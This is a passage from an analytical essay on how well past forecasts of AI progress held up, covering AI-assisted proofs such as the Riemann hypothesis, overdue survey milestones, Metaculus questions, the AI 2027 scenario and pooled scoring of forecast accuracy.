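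Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last, but not that the formal statement matches the real problem or that the accompanying paper contains the same argument. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code did not match its 166-page paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI says the mismatch may have arisen because its models found two different proofs.

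In December researchers still had less confidence in the proof than in the later Riemann proof, according to a BBC report cited in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) noted that they had yet to release a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

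### OpenAI's October results

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. Internazionale reports that by early December three had been withdrawn because of an error and fewer than half had been formally verified. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 results for the same release, most of them from a single prompt. The numbers may differ because some results take up more than one manuscript.

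A single prompt is far less human help than the Navier–Stokes agents received, so the October release is the best evidence that AI can do research mathematics on its own. However, most of the manuscripts lack the checks that would show how much of the mathematics is correct. Referees will also need a long time to judge whether hundreds of papers meet the standards of top journals.

At least one recent AI proof looks good enough. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 19 October 2026) reported that human experts had worked through an AI's proof of it, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs. One mathematician called the implications "staggering".

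On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to rotate a needle, from three dimensions to any number. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-assumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem. OpenAI released the AI's output for both so experts could start working through it.

The third concerns the Millennium problem about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving it requires proving that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles (the "mass gap"). OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first. A committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. The committee has published about a million lines of code but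 not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand".

In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Millennium problem, called the proof a very important milestone. The proof covers only half of the problem, so the problem still counts as unsolved. The proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no such foundation for the other half, the mass gap, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

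### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the zeros at the negative even integers. The zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing.

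Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper. Within a day, the two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent proof checkers. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument, which helps to rule out a bug in Lean itself. Andrew Sutherland at MIT repeated the checks, one of which took over 72 hours.

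A 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, came out on the same day as Alpöge's. Mathematicians using AI models found problems in Masullo's proof within about eight hours.

Five days after Alpöge's release, colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version also passed the checks. Human-readable explanations are further behind. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing a 265-page guide, but Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports that a central part of the argument still relies on the code. Others have written versions of over 1,000 pages with extensive help from AI. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that nobody had completed an independent human review as of 1 December.

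Alpöge had guided Claude for months. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps in areas where he admits he isn't yet an expert.

### Do the results meet the survey's wording?

**The milestone of solving a long-standing problem has arguably been met.** The Riemann proof leaves little doubt that a problem of the right kind has been solved. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, put his confidence in it at 98 or 99%. But experts guided the work for months, which is plainly "more input from humans". The Navier–Stokes work comes closer to what the survey question describes, because OpenAI gave its agents a list of unsolved problems, although its staff then kept intervening.

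The task could still be counted as met, for two reasons. First, the staff mostly moved agents between problems and passed on intermediate results. Codex was already doing some of the work, and a leading laboratory could probably automate those jobs within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires. Second, OpenAI describes no comparable steering for the Euler result, which also settled a famous open question. A judge who accepted both that proof and OpenAI's account could call the task met under its existing wording.

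No one has yet shown that AI can do the publishable-theorems task, which requires it to come up with theorems as well as prove them. The October release suggests that AI can prove new theorems routinely, and the quasi-Riemann proof suggests that at least some belong in a top journal. But when a person's prompt states the problem, the person has already done the first part of the task. AI may well be able to do that part too, since laboratories have had good reason to concentrate on famous problems, which make better demonstrations than good new questions. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, observed that Anthropic and OpenAI had been attacking harder and harder problems to demonstrate what their models could do. This focus may be why the task that respondents expected later now has the better claim to be done.

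Mathematicians' main objection to these proofs is that they explain very little. Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading user of Lean, says of the Riemann proof that nobody yet knows why the theorem is true. This objection is irrelevant to the long-standing problem task, because the survey asked only whether AI could solve a problem. It matters more for publishable theorems, since a journal can reject a correct paper that its referees can't follow.

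People had nearly finished the work on Navier–Stokes and the first half of Yang–Mills, so those results were less of a leap, but they still came earlier than forecast. Survey respondents in 2023 could have considered that mathematicians might bring some of these problems within AI's reach, and they still put the date at 2050.

### How large the error would be

| What counts | Date | Years before the median | Elapsed time ÷ forecast time |
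|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing problem: feasible a year before the Navier–Stokes proof | September 2025 | 25 | 0.07 |
| Long-standing problem: the Navier–Stokes proof | September 2026 | 24 | 0.11 |
| Long-standing problem: the Riemann proof | November 2026 | 24 | 0.11 |
| Long-standing problem: the Riemann proof, once it meets the Clay Institute's rules | 2029, if a journal publishes it in 2027 | 21 | 0.2 |
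| Publishable theorems, if the October release counts | October 2026 | 19 | 0.14 |

An error of 24 years would be three times the error for finding and patching a security flaw, and more than twice the superforecasters' error on olympiad gold. It would be larger partly because the forecast was so long, but the ratio of elapsed to forecast time is also lower, at 0.11 compared with about 0.18 for the security task.

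The Clay Institute still treats the Riemann hypothesis as open. Its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal, a two-year wait and general acceptance among mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge can have the prize, and that its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from before AI. Even if the milestone is dated from the institute's acceptance, the forecast would be about two decades too late, provided that the proof stands and the human guidance doesn't disqualify it.

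The size of the error therefore depends little on which proof and date one chooses, and far more on how strictly the judge reads "without more input from humans". On a strict reading, neither the Riemann proof nor the Navier–Stokes proof counts. If the Euler result does not count either, the error in the 2050 forecast cannot be measured yet.

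## Milestones that came late or have not come

Almost every milestone so far came earlier than somebody had forecast, but a collection of completed milestones over-represents early ones. A fair search for late ones requires lists written before the results were known. An item on such a list is late if its median forecast date passed before AI could do it, not yet due if that date is still ahead, and untested if nobody has seriously tried it.

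### Overdue tasks in the researcher surveys

The best list of milestones is the one AI Impacts wrote for its 2016 survey, because the 2022 and 2023 surveys reused all 32 tasks. Respondents in 2016 gave 28 of them a median date of 2026 or earlier, so nearly the whole list is now due. Respondents in 2022 mostly gave later dates, with only six medians of 2026 or earlier.

Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 forecasts in February 2023. He counted a task as feasible only if an AI system had publicly done it, and he allowed for the extra year in the survey's definition. By his reading, the respondents had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to become feasible that much sooner (0.29).

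Errors in both directions partly cancel out in the total. Respondents had given eight tasks at least an even chance by Levermore's cut-off date, and his estimates imply that about five should have happened. Four did: grouping unfamiliar images, sorting long lists, answering factual questions and winning at poker. The other four were Angry Birds, StarCraft, learning Atari games quickly and folding laundry. Of the 24 tasks that respondents thought less likely, about four should have happened, and six did, mostly in language, coding and video. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

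The table shows the main tasks that AI had not achieved by early 2023 but was expected to achieve by 2026, according to the 2016 forecasts. The last column is a judgement.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Late on both forecasts, barely tested |
| Beat the best humans at StarCraft | 2021 | 2025 | Late on both forecasts, barely tested since 2019 |
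| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2021 | 2027 | Late on the first forecast only |
| Fold laundry as well as people do | 2021 to 2022 | 2027 | Late on the first forecast only |
| Handle phone banking as well as people do | 2022 | 2027 | Probably feasible, a little late on the first |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Probably feasible, roughly on time on the first |
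| Play a random new game like a novice after ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | Only just due on the first |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | Only just due on the first |

The worst of the missed forecasts is for Angry Birds. Survey respondents in 2016 were 90% sure that AI would beat the best players by 2022, and respondents in 2022 expected this milestone sooner than any other on the list. Small academic teams have competed at the game since 2012, but the leading laboratories have shown little interest. The academic teams have far smaller budgets, so their results are weak evidence of whether a leading laboratory could do it.

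StarCraft is a similar case. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players on the game's official server, and the company then moved on to other problems. AlphaStar read the game through a data feed, whereas the survey task requires playing from video of the screen. Nobody knows whether another year of work would have produced a system that beat the champions while playing from video.

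Laundry folding is a better candidate for a real delay, because robotics companies have tried hard to automate it. To meet the survey's standard, a robot must fold clothes as quickly and as well as a typical clothing-shop employee. In October 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot emptying a dryer and folding the clothes, but much more slowly than a person. The task is about five years late by the 2016 forecast, unless a laboratory could have built a faster machine without showing it, but it isn't due until 2027 by the 2022 forecast.

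Six tasks had median dates before 2027 in the 2022 forecasts. AI had done four of them by early 2023, and the other two, Angry Birds and StarCraft, are late. Another sixteen tasks, half the list, have a median of 2027. Several of these involve games or physical objects, so the number of late tasks could rise quickly over the next year.

The evidence is mixed on whether respondents knew which tasks would be hard. When Levermore shuffled the 2016 forecasts among the tasks, the Brier score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that they did. Alexander compared the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master tasks with the actual order and found almost no relationship, a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. Both could be right. Levermore's result comes from a single shuffle, and part of the respondents' advantage came from knowing that writing a best-selling novel is harder than sorting a list,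 which doesn't require knowing whether doing laundry is harder than writing essays.

### Driverless cars and household robots

Company leaders made some of the boldest forecasts about physical AI. In January 2022 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that he would be shocked if its cars didn't drive themselves more safely than a human that year. At the end of 2022 Tesla still required its customers to watch the road. When Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat. In September 2022 Kyle Vogt, who ran General Motors' robotaxi business Cruise, expected $1 billion of revenue in 2025. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

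Both forecasts failed, but Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 and was operating in several American cities by 2026. Driving on any road and making a large business of it came late. A working robotaxi also needs people nearby for jobs that a human driver would do without thinking. Observer (2026) mentions reports that Waymo pays delivery workers to close doors that passengers have left open.

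Truck driving is not overdue yet, because researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to be able to drive a truck by 2027. When AI Impacts asked about truck drivers again in 2023, the question was about feasibility, so a slow rollout would not prove the forecast wrong. The forecast would be wrong if a machine still cost more than a driver by the forecast date.

Household robots are also hard to call late. In September 2022 Musk showed a prototype of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and said that it would probably be on sale in three to five years, which means by September 2027 at the latest. The critic Gary Marcus predicted that in 2026 domestic robots such as Optimus would be "all demo and very little product".

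Musk and Vogt were both selling the products they described, and investors tend to reward optimism. Their errors are therefore much better evidence about corporate promises than about whether independent forecasters were too optimistic about robots.

### Metaculus' "weakly general AI" question

The milestone that has moved away most visibly is on Metaculus. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has drawn about 1,800 forecasters. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, set four conditions:

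- The system must reliably pass a Turing test (holding a conversation that judges can't tell from a human's) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-admission exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers.
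- It must learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system must do all four. It must, for instance, be able to explain its answer to an exam question or describe its progress in the game, so a developer can't just join four specialised programs together. Either a demonstration or a credible statement from the developer can resolve the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

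In March 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick relayed a claim that AI had met three of the four criteria. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left the Atari game. That is too generous a reading of the rules. GPT-3 came close to 90% only on the original Winograd questions and did much worse on the robust version. GPT-4.5 passed in five-minute conversations, and the Loebner contest no longer runs. The developers would also have to show how many SAT papers were in the training data. Current models very likely have the first three abilities, but the rules require one unified system, and the claim relies on three different models.

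The median forecast moved later as AI improved:

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | The harder "general AI" question |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | not compared |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

Over eleven months, the forecast date moved sixteen months further into the future. The change was not steady, since Metaculus also showed a median of 3 September 2027 at some point after October 2025.

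The forecast dates could have moved about this much later just because time passed, without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. In August 2025 they had put a quarter of their probability on dates before 9 January 2026. When that day passed without a resolution, a forecaster with otherwise unchanged views would have had to spread that quarter over later dates. The new median would be the old 62.5th percentile, which was in late 2028 by linear interpolation between the published quartiles.

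Forecasts for the harder question support this reading. That question requires a system to pass a Turing test, answer expert questions in any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. The median date moved several months earlier between October 2025 and July 2026. If forecasters had lost confidence in AI progress, both dates should have moved later.

The Atari game may not fully explain the delay either. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a much stricter limit of 30 minutes' learning, and in November 2025 its median forecast was 29 April 2026. At about the same time, the median for weakly general AI was October 2027. Only 62 people had forecast on the game, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that forecasters expected much of the delay to come from getting one general system to do everything, or from waiting for someone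 to run the test, since laboratories have little to gain from teaching their latest model a game from 1984.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. It came after the forecasts of 2021 to 2023, but it is a useful comparison because it was already aggressive and its numerical predictions can be tested.

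AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measurable parts of the scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, calculated by comparing how far each measure had moved with how far it was predicted to move by then. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted in the scenario.

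The 65% is an average by category, chosen so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. Taking all 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. One of the most important categories, the length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time, also has two possible grades. That length grew at 1.04 times the pace in the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

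One of the lowest grades went to the forecast for AI "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters had set their starting estimate for early 2025 before METR published an experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and they then lowered it. By the end of 2025, they thought uplift had only reached their original estimate for early 2025. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, because part of the shortfall came from a starting estimate that was too high rather than from slow progress.

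The grade rose later in 2026. A comment on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, reported that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than it had been at the grading, and that valuation was about on track. The larger reversal came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that one measure had run five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would historically have been. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. As a result, they moved their dates for automated AI research sharply earlier.

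The estimate is based on a METR report published five days earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and would not have been surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. At the low end of that range, the lead over *AI 2027* might well disappear. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it called proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by exactly how much.

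Evidence from OpenAI, however, suggests that progress was slower than *AI 2027* forecast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined the real tasks that AI does inside the company. From June to October 2026, the length of task that it completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in *AI 2027* or in extrapolations of METR's chart. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, while real research is messy. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different companies and different measures. AI could double the pace at which test scores rise and still be much less useful on work that no test covers. For now, the evidence that progress was slower than forecast is easier to check than the evidence that it was faster.

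### Forecasts of economic use

People who expected AI to transform work within months have a poor record. jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong who collects and grades AI predictions every year, found that most of those about 2025 overestimated how fast AI would progress. One commentator expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six months of improvements. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata graded this false "in the relevant sense", though commenters pointed out that he hadn't said whose code he meant or how to count it. Anthropic reported that AI wrote just over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, so even if he meant only Anthropic's code, the forecast was at least eight months late.

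Some forecasters on her list also overestimated technical progress. One predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but she gives the best score as 37.2%. If the same result settles the Metaculus question on that benchmark, the later median forecast of 51.9% was also about 15 points too high. Another forecaster, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came eight months after that deadline, from a model outside the o-series.

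She acknowledges that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI, so her collection can't show that forecasters in general were too optimistic. It does show that a person can find many late milestones, or many early ones, by choosing which forecasters to include.

The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed is a fairer check on economic forecasts, because all 421 participants answered a fixed set of questions. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure that was several months old, but correcting it would have closed only part of the gap. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. These forecasters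 already expected faster AI progress than most people did, so their large underestimate of revenue is strong evidence against the idea that economic forecasts are always too high.

Revenue can grow quickly while some products disappoint. Observer's review found that AI agents had done well in research and coding, but consumers had shown little interest in web browsers that act on their behalf. Walmart got poor results selling through OpenAI's Instant Checkout, then did better with a chatbot inside its own app. *AI 2027* had predicted that consumer agents would struggle to win widespread use in 2025, and its authors graded that forecast as correct.

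### Why these milestones are late

The difficulty of physical work explains the delays with laundry and cars, but not those with Angry Birds and spreadsheets. The games are hard because they require learning something new from very little experience. A person can pick up an unfamiliar Atari game in a few minutes, while the systems of the early 2020s typically needed hours of play, even when researchers had designed them to learn quickly.

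General-purpose models have begun to close that gap. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored ten forecasts the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made in January for the end of the year. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps spread over months. In June, Anthropic's Fable model finished a remake in about 50 hours, close to what a ten-year-old might need. On *Slay the Spire 2*, a newer strategy game, AI agents won six of ten runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a slightly harder one, even with software written specially for the game. In August, Cotra judged that game-playing was a bit ahead of what she had expected in January, although it had been years late on the 2016 forecasts.

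Reliability matters more in work with many steps. Cotra had given an 80% chance that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of 2026, and a 20% chance that it could organise a wedding for 100. By August she couldn't tell whether AI could organise the party. Every part of the job looked easy, but no one had documented a full success, perhaps because setting up the agent would take more effort than a birthday party is worth. AI was clearly far from being able to organise the wedding, which she attributed to poor reliability and judgement. Neither milestone is late, because both forecasts run to the end of the year.

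The lack of an AI that can plan a wedding from start to finish is still stronger evidence of AI's limits than the lack of one that can beat the champions at Angry Birds. Couples would pay for a wedding planner, so companies have good reason to build one and would certainly advertise it. There is no comparable market for an Angry Birds player, so a laboratory that could build one in a few months might never do so.

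## What the pooled track records show

Scoring a whole set of forecasts is a fairer test than picking out milestones that came early or late. Analysts have done this for AI at least seven times. Forecasts that came due by mid-2023 show little overall bias, and most of those that came due later were too low, although not on every kind of question. Some of the analyses overlap because more than one scored Metaculus' AI questions.

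### Forecasts that came due by mid-2023

The earliest pooled result is the opposite of the later ones. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of the 64 AI questions Metaculus had resolved by then, which found weak evidence that the site's users expected too much progress. The analysis scored the forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, so users got no credit for answers that became obvious later.

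Users most clearly overestimated progress on the yes-or-no questions. Their probabilities implied that about 17.5 of 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer. The Brier score on these questions was 0.203, almost exactly what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect, so the overestimate would not have been visible from the score alone. This can happen because anyone who gives an event less than 50% gets a better (lower) score than expected when it doesn't happen. For example, a forecaster who says 40% should expect a score of 0.24 if 40% is right, but gets 0.16 if the event doesn't happen.

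On 16 questions about quantities, eight results were faster than forecast and eight were slower. Only two fell within the middle half of the forecast range, where a calibrated forecaster would expect eight. Users were far too confident, but they did not consistently predict results that were too fast or too slow. The questions about dates were harder to interpret because most were still open. Users had given 11 of them at least a 25% chance of resolving by July 2021. Based on the users' probabilities, about seven of those should have resolved by then, and four did.

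The main weakness is that the yes-or-no questions all ran for less than a year, and half ran for no more than 77 days. Forecasters who overestimate progress over eleven weeks may still underestimate it over five years. Some questions resolved "no" only because no laboratory tried a benchmark, or because nobody submitted a result to a journal as the question required. Up to 40 overdue questions were also unresolved, and remained so 18 months later.

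Machine-learning researchers looked about right in the same period. Levermore gave the 2016 ESPAI a Brier score of 0.21 on its 32 tasks, and then recalculated the score with every date moved:

| Change to the researchers' dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

(The lower figure for the first row is from his summary, and the higher one is from his detailed results.) He took this as a reason to be slightly more sceptical of estimates that are more than 1.5 times nearer or further away than the researchers'.

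Part of this pattern comes from rounding. Levermore used each forecast's probability for the latest date before his cut-off of 5.5 years instead of fitting a curve, so a task given 10% at three years and 50% at ten counted as 10%. Seventeen of the 96 median answers were exactly five years. Making every date 1.2 times later moves all seventeen to six years, past the cut-off, which changes the score more than a one-year delay should.

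A score of 0.21 is not very impressive either. Levermore counted ten of the 32 tasks as achieved, and someone who knew only that total and gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. He estimates that his shortcuts made the researchers' score 5 to 10% worse than it should have been, so they probably beat this simple guess, but not by much. His count is also uncertain, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 tasks.

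Prieto's own study is the most informative of the early analyses, because he separated the questions by kind. Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions, with deadlines from six months to over six years away, and offered prize money for accuracy. By June 2023 Metaculus had resolved 69 of them without ambiguity. The pooled forecasts showed no bias, but the categories did:

- Forecasts of benchmark scores were too low.
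- Forecasts of computing power, such as the performance of the best graphics chips per dollar, were too high.
- Forecasts of the number of new papers in various branches of machine learning were too high.
- Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, by an amount that chance could explain.

With more benchmark questions and fewer about papers, the same forecasters would have looked too slow.

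Prieto doubted that the results showed AI doing surprisingly well on tidy tests while its effects on the world lagged behind. Several of the questions that weren't about tests had little to do with AI progress. One set concerned the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. In replies to comments, Prieto attributed the biggest misses on computing to a jump in the price of graphics chips, which he thought was caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Most of the forecasts also came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, or very soon after.

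The forecasts weren't very accurate, whether they expected too much progress or too little. Their average log score was 0.70 bits, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's questions about dates and quantities. This means forecasters typically put about 1.6 times as much probability around the right answer as an even spread would have, compared with 4.5 times across the site. When they expected too much, they were often badly wrong, with more results below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Accuracy didn't depend noticeably on how far ahead the deadline was or how many people took part. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, Metaculus' own analysis of 88 AI questions about dates and quantities, reported slightly better results. Users got a continuous ranked probability score of 0.096, where lower is better, compared with 0.172 for an uninformed baseline. This score measures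 overall accuracy, so forecasters could do well on it and still tend to expect too much or too little on benchmarks.

Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to that point, but he expected forecasters to learn from it. In August 2023 Metaculus opened a question to test this, on the average percentile at which future benchmark results would fall. An average of 0.5 would mean no bias, and anything higher would mean that forecasts were still too low. Metaculus doesn't seem to have publicised the result, so only other forecasts can show whether its users learned.

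### A tournament that went beyond AI

If forecasters underestimate AI only because they underestimate technological change in general, they should underestimate other technologies too. The XPT offers a test of this because its participants forecast several technologies at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

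Participants underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology. On the three language-model benchmarks and the olympiad gold, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave it 24.6%. The two climate results it describes were misses in the other direction:

| Result for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
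|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

So these forecasters did not generally expect too little progress. The table also makes the experts' better record on AI less impressive. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may have known more about AI, or they may just have been optimistic about technology, and AI happened to progress quickly.

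Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average was at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

However, individual participants did not beat two rules that need no judgement, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did no better than the trend rule.

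The rules did well partly because of the questions the organisers chose. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change works very well for forecasting the use of nuclear weapons, but very badly for benchmark scores. The best score on MATH was 50% in mid-2022, and assuming no change would have kept the forecast there through 2024, 30 points below the experts' median forecast, which was itself too low. The result is therefore poor evidence that judgement adds nothing to AI forecasts, though it does suggest that forecasters should have a reason for departing from a trend.

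The AI part of this record is also small. Its three benchmark scores rose together, so it is closer to two independent observations than to four.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited the 421 participants mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were not typical of AI researchers. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of HLMI leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analysed the answers together.

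The last column below divides the actual change by the change that the median forecast implied, so 1 means that progress matched the forecast.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Actual change ÷ forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
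| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.15 |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert scores 1. The result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks a newer model might have scored higher.

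On average, the five benchmarks rose about 1.2 times as much as forecast, a modest error compared with those of 2021. The forecasts in Steinhardt's first Hypermind contest, also made less than a year ahead, missed one benchmark by almost 38 points.

The near-perfect median on FrontierMath owed much to luck, however. The median of forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3's score was around 30% below the final result, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% too high. The pooled median was close because these errors offset each other. Some of the later forecasts also started from too high a base. OpenAI had measured o3's score at 24%, but the final result was decided by Epoch AI's evaluations, and Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was 18.7%.

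Some participants had expected laboratories to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. Others thought the tasks looked hard and didn't extrapolate the trend.

The revenue forecast was the largest miss. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times. Although the survey's figure for revenue at the end of 2024 was outdated, even tripling the real total of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

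The participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would move from low to medium, 65% that autonomy would do the same, and 30% that chemical, biological and nuclear risks would move from medium to high. All three happened, and OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The Brier score on the three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance. Many participants had doubted that models could help develop a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but the chemical, biological and nuclear rating could also rise if models gave meaningful help to people with only basic training.

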